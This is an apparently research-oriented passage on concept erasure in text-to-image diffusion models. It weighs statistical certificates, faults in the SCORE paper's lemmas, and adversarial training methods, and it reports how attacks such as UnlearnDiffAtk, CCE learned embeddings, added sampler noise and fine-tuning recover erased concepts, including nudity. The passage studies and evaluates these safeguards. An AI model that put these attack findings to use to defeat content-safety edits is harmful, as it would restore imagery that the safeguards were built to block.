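The bound is exact for this model up to K = 100, so no tighter bound can be derived from the average alone. At K = 1,000, the attacker can pick any single prompt, and the bound no longer excludes any outcome.

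If an attacker draws m prompts from Q and keeps the best one, K is at most m, because the chance that a given prompt is among the draws is at most m times its weight in Q. A 1% bound is therefore useless against an attacker who can choose the best of 100 prompts, and the 11% bound from a discriminator with 55% accuracy is useless against one who can choose the best of ten.

There is no bound for prompts outside Q. Fu and colleagues give "a four-legged pet that barks" as an indirect request for a dog. If Q gives that phrase no weight, no finite K covers it, and the model could draw a dog every time it received the phrase without affecting the average.

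The average is still useful to a company that counts unwanted images across all its users. If 2% of prompts come from outside Q and the rest are drawn from Q, dogs appear in at most about 3% of images. But the guarantee doesn't limit how often dogs appear for a user who sends prompts from outside Q.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep generating images. If each image independently has probability p of showing a dog, the chance of at least one dog in n images is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 images at 1% each, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier. To keep the total chance below 1% over 100 images, p must be about 0.01%.

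When some prompts are worse than others, changing prompts between attempts helps the attacker. In the model with ten bad prompts, an attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times succeeds 1% of the time. Drawing a new random prompt for each attempt raises this to 63%.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei et al., 2026) measures the effect of repeated sampling on erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 200 nudity prompts, first with one fixed starting noise per prompt and then with 20 new ones. For prompts that produced no nudity in the first test, nudity appeared in 7% of the new images from ESD, 22% from MACE and 25% from UCE. If each of these prompts had ESD's 7% rate, 77% of them would produce nudity at least once in 20 attempts. The actual share is lower if the failures are concentrated in a few prompts.

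Komaei Koma and colleagues then changed the training to focus on starting noises that still produced the concept. With ESD, this reduced the failures from 510 to 201 in 4,000 images. At that rate of 5% per image, an adversary making 20 attempts with freshly drawn prompts would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Komaei Koma and colleagues say their results don't certify worst-case removal.

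### SCORE's claims about attackers

In the SCORE paper, Fu and colleagues claim much stronger protection. Lemma 3.3 states that if the image X and the kind of prompt C have zero mutual information, they will still have zero mutual information under any distribution of adversarial prompts. In the proof, they say that the adversarial images come from the same distribution P(X|C). But P(X|C) is an average over the training prompts, and the attacker changes which prompts go into that average.

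Suppose a developer has tried to erase both "dog" and "cat", and the edited model responds to four equally likely prompts as follows.

| Prompt | Image |
|---|---|
| "a park" | An empty park |
| "a dog in a park" | A dog |
| "a cat in a park" | A dog |
| "a dog and a cat in a park" | An empty park |

The model draws a dog when the prompt mentions a dog or a cat but not both (an "exclusive or"). Half the prompts that mention a dog produce one, and so do half of those that don't. The same is true of prompts that do and don't mention a cat. The mutual information between the image and each word is therefore zero, yet the prompt "a dog in a park" produces a dog every time.

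If the attacker uses only the first two prompts, the image reveals which one was used, so Lemma 3.3 is false. The example also contradicts two theorems about combining concepts. According to Theorem 4.6, an erased concept stays independent of the image once a second, independent concept is known. But in the example, once we know that the prompt doesn't mention a cat, we can tell from the image whether it mentions a dog. According to Theorem 4.18, if each concept separately has zero mutual information with the image, then so do all of them together. In the example, the two concepts together have one bit. The proof assumes that the joint information is at most the sum of the separate amounts, but for independent concepts it is at least that sum.

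Theorem 4.6 does hold when the image always reveals the second concept. If every image clearly showed whether the prompt asked for Van Gogh's style, an ideal discriminator could check for dogs within each style separately, so zero information about dogs overall would mean zero within each style. This covers the paper's example of a dog in Van Gogh's style, provided the training prompts include it, but not two erased concepts, since the aim is for the image to reveal neither.

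A tester would easily catch the model in the table, because half its neutral prompts produce dogs. A rarer failure is harder to notice. Suppose every prompt ends with one of 1,000 filler phrases that don't otherwise affect the image. The model draws a dog only when "dog" is followed by the first phrase or "object" is followed by the second. Both kinds of prompt then produce dogs 0.1% of the time, so the mutual information is zero, but an attacker who finds the first phrase always succeeds.

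The conclusion of Lemma 3.3 can also be true without offering any protection. If an attacker always asks for a dog, C never varies, so its mutual information with the image is zero even for an unedited model.

According to Theorem 4.12, an adaptive attacker's chance of extracting C falls exponentially with the number of queries. This can't be right, because an attacker can always ignore the extra images. If each image independently shows C with probability p, the chance of failure after q queries is (1 − p)^q, so failure, rather than success, becomes exponentially less likely.

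Perhaps "extracting C" means guessing which kind of prompt produced the images. A coin toss would then be right half the time, so the best attacker's success rate can't fall towards zero. If the images aren't perfectly independent of C, more queries raise it. In the earlier example of a faint tint, a classifier is right 55% of the time with one image, and would be right about 84% of the time with 100 images from the same kind of prompt. Fu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to argue that estimation error shrinks with more queries, but a more accurate estimate helps the attacker.

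The paper's limitations section is more cautious, and states that "highly novel paraphrases or composite prompts may still elicit traces of erased concepts". Lemma 3.3 and Theorem 4.6 would rule out such traces if both results were correct and training had achieved independence.

### What a worst-case guarantee needs

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) states the stronger requirement. A model achieves ε-robust unlearning if, for every prompt, the probability that its image shows the concept is at most ε. To prove this, a developer has to define the set of allowed inputs and prove an upper bound on g that holds across the whole set. Near access-freeness applies to every prompt, but only relative to a safe model's response. The 2026 certificate defines a set of embeddings but bounds an average over it rather than the maximum.

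For a short published list of prompts, testing is enough to establish a bound. Suppose a tester generates 299 independent images from each of 1,000 prompts, 299,000 in total, and a perfect detector finds no dogs. If any prompt had a dog probability above 1%, the chance of seeing no dogs in its 299 images would be below 5%. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that every prompt on the list has a dog probability of at most 1%.

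Testing every prompt a person could type is impossible. Stable Diffusion 1.4 accepts up to 75 tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, which allows roughly 10³⁵² sequences. Some users can also supply inputs other than text. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests erased models with text, learned embeddings, and starting noise recovered from images. If an attacker controls both the embedding and the starting noise of a deterministic sampler, no randomness remains. Each input then produces a dog with a probability of either 0% or 100%, so one success makes the maximum probability 100%.

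Like any other attack, gradient search gives only a lower limit on the maximum. It follows small improvements from a starting point, so it can stop at a local peak or stall where g is almost flat. It may also optimise the wrong quantity. Mansi and colleagues describe an attack, P4D, that searches for an embedding that makes the edited model's noise predictions match those of an unprotected model. The closest match isn't necessarily the embedding most likely to produce the concept.

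Even if a developer could prove a worst-case limit, meeting it might damage related concepts. Wang and colleagues measure how much of a concept's region in the model's internal activations overlaps with other concepts. They estimate this share, κ, at 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle". They prove that ε-robust unlearning must move the activations for other concepts by at least κ(1 − ε)/L on average, where L is an upper bound on how fast the concept's probability can change with the activations.

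The theorem depends on an assumption about how prompts are spread across the regions. Without it, prompts about puppies and Labradors could cover most of the dog region while making up a tiny share of all non-dog prompts, so the average movement could be small. The experiments fit the predicted pattern. STEREO, a method designed to resist attacks, reduced a score for preserving neighbouring concepts from 100 to 32.0 when it erased "castle" and to 1.8 when it erased "dog".

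### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant can turn tests at a finite number of points into a limit for everything between them. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every allowed embedding is within r of a tested one, then

maximum of g ≤ highest tested value + L × r

Checking a finite set of points could work on the line segments used in the 2026 certificate. For a segment of length ℓ with L = 1/ℓ, the bound from 50 evenly spaced points would be only one percentage point above the highest value of g among them. This can't work for the full embedding space of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 59,136 dimensions. Covering a ball in that space with balls of half its radius takes at least 2⁵⁹¹³⁶ of them.

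The constant also has to be proved. Wang and colleagues assume that one exists for distances between activations. They compared pairs of ordinary prompts, such as ones that differed by a synonym or a change of scene, and found that the concept's probability never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. The largest rate in a sample is only a lower limit on the true constant, just as the worst prompt found by a search gives only a lower limit on the maximum, but they call 0.174 a conservative upper bound for the layer and concepts tested. They also measured it in the original model, and an edit could increase the rate.

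### Randomised smoothing

Adding Gaussian noise to the text vectors, as suggested earlier, would remove the need to estimate the slope. This is a form of randomised smoothing, which *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes for image classifiers. The classifier labels many copies of an input, each with different Gaussian noise, and a majority vote decides the final label. That label provably stays the same under any change to the input within a certain radius.

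For an erased model, let p be the probability of a dog for one text embedding, averaged over noise with standard deviation σ. For every embedding within distance r, the probability is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The worst possible generator draws a dog exactly when the noisy embedding falls beyond a flat boundary. Moving the embedding straight towards that boundary gives the increase in the formula, and no other generator with the same p can gain more from a move of that length.

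The table shows the result for p = 1%. The last column uses the looser limit from total variation distance given earlier for noisy text vectors.

| Distance r | Limit from smoothing | Limit from TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.5σ | 3.4% | 20.7% |
| σ | 9.2% | 39.3% |
| 2σ | 37% | 69% |

A tester who generated 299 noisy images and found no dog in any of them could conclude with 95% confidence that p ≤ 1%. The limits in the table would then apply to every embedding within the stated distance, including those no search has found. This worst-case guarantee holds only for a model that adds the noise, and an attacker with a copy of the weights could leave the noise out.

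Existing work applies such certificates to other systems. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that generate text from images, but leaves open how to add suitable noise to the words of a prompt. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies the safety classifier LlavaGuard against combined changes to text and images.

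*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) defends language-model safety filters against added suffixes with a method called erase-and-check. It removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a chosen limit, and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter recognises the original harmful prompt, the method will also catch that prompt with any suffix up to that limit. A similar filter for an image model could block "a photo of a dog" followed by gibberish, but the certificate wouldn't cover a new description of a dog, and the model could still draw one.

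Mansi and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had applied smoothing or erase-and-check to text-to-image generation. Nobody appears to have published work since then that applies either method to an erased model.

The main difficulty with smoothing may be keeping the model useful, because the inequality also applies to concepts the model should keep, such as cats. For the model to draw a cat 90% of the time for "a cat" but only 1% of the time for "a dog", the two embeddings must be at least 3.6σ apart. At that minimum distance, a certificate with radius σ around "a dog" reaches only 28% of the way to "a cat". The guarantee would cover "a four-legged pet that barks" only if its embedding were within σ of the embedding of "a dog", and it is unclear whether ordinary paraphrases are that close.

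## How have erased models held up under attack?

Researchers have recovered erased concepts from most of the methods they have attacked, usually by finding an input that the training did not cover. Their attacks test the assumptions behind a bound: that prompts come from Q, that the detector recognises the concept, that users can only type prompts, and that the weights stay fixed.

Some developers train against such attacks by searching for prompts or text embeddings that make the edited model produce the concept. This is called adversarial erasure, a term also used for FADE and SCORE, which instead train against a discriminator that predicts which kind of prompt produced an image.

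### Training against a search

Let S be the set of inputs an attacker may use, and let g_θ(c) be the probability that a model with weights θ draws the concept when it receives input c. The ideal training goal is

minimise over θ: [ max over c in S of g_θ(c) ] + penalty for damage to other concepts

This is a min-max problem. The inner maximum is the worst-case generation probability over S, so computing it would give a worst-case guarantee. In practice, developers replace g with a loss on the network's noise predictions, and the maximum with the worst input that a short search finds. The search may miss a worse input, so a low loss at the end of training does not bound the worst-case probability.

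The methods differ mainly in how they shorten the search. *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) lets the attacker shift each coordinate of the concept's text embedding by at most 0.1. At every training update, it picks one denoising step at random, looks for the shift that best restores the concept at that step, and applies ESD's loss to the shifted embedding. Searching over all the denoising steps at every update would take too much computation.

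*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against an attacker that adds a vector to the prompt. The search for this vector takes 30 steps per update. Because the attacker's loss isn't the exact opposite of the developer's, Zhang and colleagues call the problem bi-level optimisation, a more general form of min-max. Cutting the search to one step reduced the time per update from 79 seconds to 12, but raised the success rate of later attacks from 21% to 29%.

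In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured how much these shortcuts miss. They ran several searches against partly erased models and used CLIP to score how well the images matched the concept. A search that averaged over ten denoising steps at a time scored 26.2, compared with 25.0 for a search like AdvUnlearn's and 23.8 for one like RACE's. Their method, S-GRACE, keeps RACE's fast search but adds a term that keeps the embedding close in meaning to the concept, as measured by the original text encoder, which raised the score to 24.7. In their timings, S-GRACE erases a concept in 4 minutes, compared with 72 minutes for RACE and 1,170 for AdvUnlearn.

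AEGIS (Li et al., 2026) searches for two embeddings. One restores the concept, as in AdvUnlearn. The other is meant to lie near the centre of a group of related words, such as "nudity", "naked" and "sexual", and training pushes the model away from that centre instead of from a single word. To save time, AEGIS takes one search step per training round and carries the result into the next round.

### Attack success before and after

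All four papers test the erasure of nudity with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that requires access to the model's weights but produces a prompt anyone could type. The table gives each paper's own figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4. "Before" refers to a model edited with plain ESD. A lower FID means better images.

| Method | Part of the model trained | Attack success before | Attack success after | FID before | FID after |
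|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Denoising network | 80% | 47% | 18.9 | 25.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 73.2% | 21.1% | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 80% | 12.7% | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| AEGIS | Denoising network | 73.2% | 8.5% | 18.2 | 17.4 |

The FID figures are comparable only within a row, because the papers computed them on different sets of images. RACE damaged image quality considerably. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE scored worse than ESD by about one point or less, and AEGIS did slightly better than ESD, though not as well as the unedited model, which scored 16.7.

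Artistic styles are easier to keep erased. Attacks on Van Gogh's style succeeded 36% of the time against ESD, and 0% to 12% of the time against the four newer methods. Broad categories of harmful content are harder to keep erased. For illegal activity, RACE lowered the success rate only from 85% to 80%, and S-GRACE only to 73%. Yin and colleagues found that their search never converged on embeddings that represented this concept well, so the model had little to train against.

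A low attack success rate means little without a measure of image quality. When Zhang and colleagues applied plain ESD to the text encoder, attacks succeeded only 3.5% of the time, but image quality fell, with FID rising to 59. Yin and colleagues reached 0% by removing the term that preserves other concepts, and their FID rose to 87. These models resist attack because they have lost most of their ability to generate images.

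The comparison in the AEGIS paper makes AdvUnlearn look weaker than it is. Li and colleagues list AdvUnlearn's attack success rate for nudity as 64.8%, which is the figure for a version that trains the denoising network. They chose that version so that every method would edit the same part of the model. But the FID and CLIP scores in the same column match the published scores of the text-encoder version, so the column appears to combine two models. Attacks succeed 21.1% of the time (30 of 142) against the stronger text-encoder version and 8.5% of the time (12 of 142) against AEGIS.

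These experiments test the assumption about the prompt distribution. They don't contradict a bound on the average over Q, because the attacker's prompts don't come from Q. One success also doesn't show how often a prompt produces the concept with fresh noise. But 12 successes rule out any claim that typed prompts can't recover nudity from the AEGIS model.

### When the attacker can supply embeddings

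RACE and AdvUnlearn looked strong in 2024 partly because most tests used typed prompts. The CCE attack requires more access to the model. It uses Textual Inversion to learn a text embedding from images of the concept, then feeds that embedding directly to the model. Yin and colleagues used CCE to retest four methods for erasing nudity, including STEREO, which trains against embeddings that CCE has found.

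| Method | Success with typed prompts (UnlearnDiffAtk) | Success with learned embeddings (CCE) |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 47% | 71% |
| AdvUnlearn | 21% | 58% |
| S-GRACE | 13% | 60% |
| STEREO | 31% | 6% |

Each defence does best against the kind of attack it resembles. Typed prompts succeed least often against S-GRACE, but CCE defeats it more than half the time. STEREO withstands CCE, but typed prompts succeed against it more than twice as often as against S-GRACE. Testing with only one of these attacks would therefore give the wrong ranking for the other.

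A company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only text isn't exposed to CCE. But anyone who downloads the weights can use the attack, so a guarantee for a released model would have to cover embeddings as well as prompts.

Even for the same attack and erasure method, success rates vary widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues reported that CCE succeeded against AdvUnlearn 39% of the time, compared with 58% in the later test. For STEREO under UnlearnDiffAtk, the AEGIS paper reports 14% and the S-GRACE paper 31%. For ESD under Ring-A-Bell, they report 70% and 26%, respectively. Differences in search settings could explain much of the variation, since success rates grow with the search budget. TEA's average of 1.1% is even harder to compare because its tests used ready-made sets of adversarial prompts. I trust before-and-after comparisons within one paper much more than a ranking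 assembled from several.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

Lu and colleagues ask whether erasure removes a concept from the model or only stops prompts from reaching it, and they propose two accounts. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts how a prompt steers denoising, so "dog" no longer produces dogs, but the model could still generate one if steered there another way. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of dogs unlikely however the model is steered. The prompt may still steer towards a dog, but the model generates the nearest thing it can.

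Which account is right matters once someone changes the inputs or the sampler. It doesn't matter for a bound with a fixed Q and a fixed sampler, since either kind of edit can make the generation probability low. To find out which methods fit which account, Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three art styles and probed the edited models in several ways.

One probe gives the erased model visual context by having the original model carry out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps before the erased model completes the picture. Another adds extra noise after each denoising step, as described earlier for UCE, and keeps the best of several images. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept. Its last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts, where a higher figure means less damage.

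| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embeddings | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
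| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the denoising network more broadly. RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that still produce the concept and removes them with a closed-form edit. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to generate the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make images of the concept less likely.

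All seven methods look similarly successful with ordinary prompts, but the probes reveal larger differences. UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD fail every probe in the table to some extent, which fits guidance-based avoidance. Gradient ascent stays below 4% on all of these probes, as expected from destruction-based removal, though UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the concept from it 6.5% of the time.

The results for RECE show that a single test can be misleading. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the erased concept from RECE only 7.2% of the time, less than half its success rate against ESD-u. But learned embeddings recovered the concept from RECE 58.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for ESD-u. STEREO holds up well except when the original model has completed ten steps.

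The completion probe is not a practical attack, because anyone who can run the original model for ten steps could let it finish the picture. The original model may also have determined the composition by then, so some of STEREO's 21.2% could be due to the original model rather than the erased one. The figures after five steps are better evidence of what the erased model can still draw.

Adding extra noise is a more realistic attack, because anyone who has the weights can change the sampler. This attack tests the assumption that users will generate images with the sampler named in the guarantee.

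Lu and colleagues also hide part of a picture of the concept and have the erased model fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every method, compared with 78% for the unedited model. These figures are weak evidence that the methods failed, because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the original part, and could have recognised a church from the walls that were already there. A CLIP score for the filled region alone separates the methods better. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

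The methods that resist the probes also do the most damage. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts only about 52% of the time, compared with 75% after UCE. With these methods, at least, a developer who wants no probe to recover the concept may have to accept a much worse model.

### Ordinary descriptions

An erased concept can also come back without any search. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Side Effect Evaluation from 79 everyday objects in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 64 prompts per object, such as "a small red wooden car", or 5,056 in total. They also sorted the objects into 11 broader classes, such as vehicles and furniture, to test whether erasing a class also erases its members.

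Erasing a class mostly doesn't erase its members. In six categories, more than 80% of the tests produced the erased class when the prompt named a member of it, such as a car after "vehicle" was erased. This is a simple failure of generalisation, and a prompt set Q that contains only the word "vehicle" would miss it.

Adding adjectives to prompts also causes problems. The table shows how often CLIP detected the target in images from prompts that named it alone or in combination, and how often it detected concepts the edit should have preserved.

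| Method | Erased concept found | Preserved concepts found |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |

Three other automatic judges gave similar figures, so the result doesn't depend on one detector. With AdvUnlearn, 24.7% of the images from plain descriptions still showed the target, even though its training included a long search for hostile inputs near the concept's name. In its own tests, attacks on "church" succeeded only 6% of the time. The two tests used different concepts, so the gap may partly reflect which objects are hard to erase. Still, training against hostile inputs doesn't guarantee good results on ordinary prompts.

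This is partly encouraging for a statistical certificate, because a tester can write these descriptions in advance and include them in Q, and direct counting would then detect the failures. But it is hard to decide which descriptions to include.

*EMMA* (2026) extends the range to descriptions that never name the concept. The benchmark covers 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles, company logos and harmful content, and a language model wrote short and long indirect descriptions of them. To check that the descriptions were clear, four native English speakers read 94 of them and chose the intended concept from five options. They were right 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones, though only 80% for art styles. People can therefore request most of these concepts without naming them, and a Q built from names and synonyms would not test such requests.

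The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests erased models on prompts in other languages, which also fall outside Q. It uses 16,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts and measures resistance to attack, image quality and the computation each method needs. None of the methods it compared was best on every measure.

### Detectors on erased models' images

The EMMA tests also provide some of the missing evidence on whether detectors work on images from erased models. The researchers erased four objects with MACE, UCE and ESD, labelled a sample of the resulting images by hand, and compared their labels with those from three automatic classifiers. They scored agreement as the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on either list. If the hand labels are handbag, backpack and person, and the classifier reports those three plus a suitcase, the score is 3/4.

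| Classifier | Agreement on the unedited model's images | Average agreement on erased models' images |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| CLIP | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.00 | 0.37 |

This large drop is evidence against the assumption that a detector's measured accuracy carries over to the edited model, but it may overstate the effect of erasure. The unedited model's images came only from prompts that named the object, while the erased models' images also came from indirect descriptions, which may produce more complicated scenes.

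A tester can't use the scores to correct a bound either, because they combine misses with false alarms. Given these scores, though, a certificate is hard to defend if its detector's recall was measured on photographs or on the original model's images.

### When the weights change

All these tests leave the erased model's weights unchanged, but people who download a model often fine-tune it, for example to teach it a new style. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the models on images that seemed unrelated to those concepts. Erased concepts could return, even though nobody was trying to recover them.

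Replacing part of the model can also weaken erasure. Zhang and colleagues took the text encoder that AdvUnlearn had trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and put it into other models without further training. In version 1.5, which is very similar, attacks meant to produce nudity succeeded 16% of the time. In DreamShaper, a customised model, they succeeded 61% of the time, down from 90% with DreamShaper's own encoder.

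A bound on prompts can't cover either case, however large its set of prompts, because it applies to one fixed set of weights. A company that hosts the model can compute a new certificate after every update, but once it releases the weights, it can't control what others do to them.
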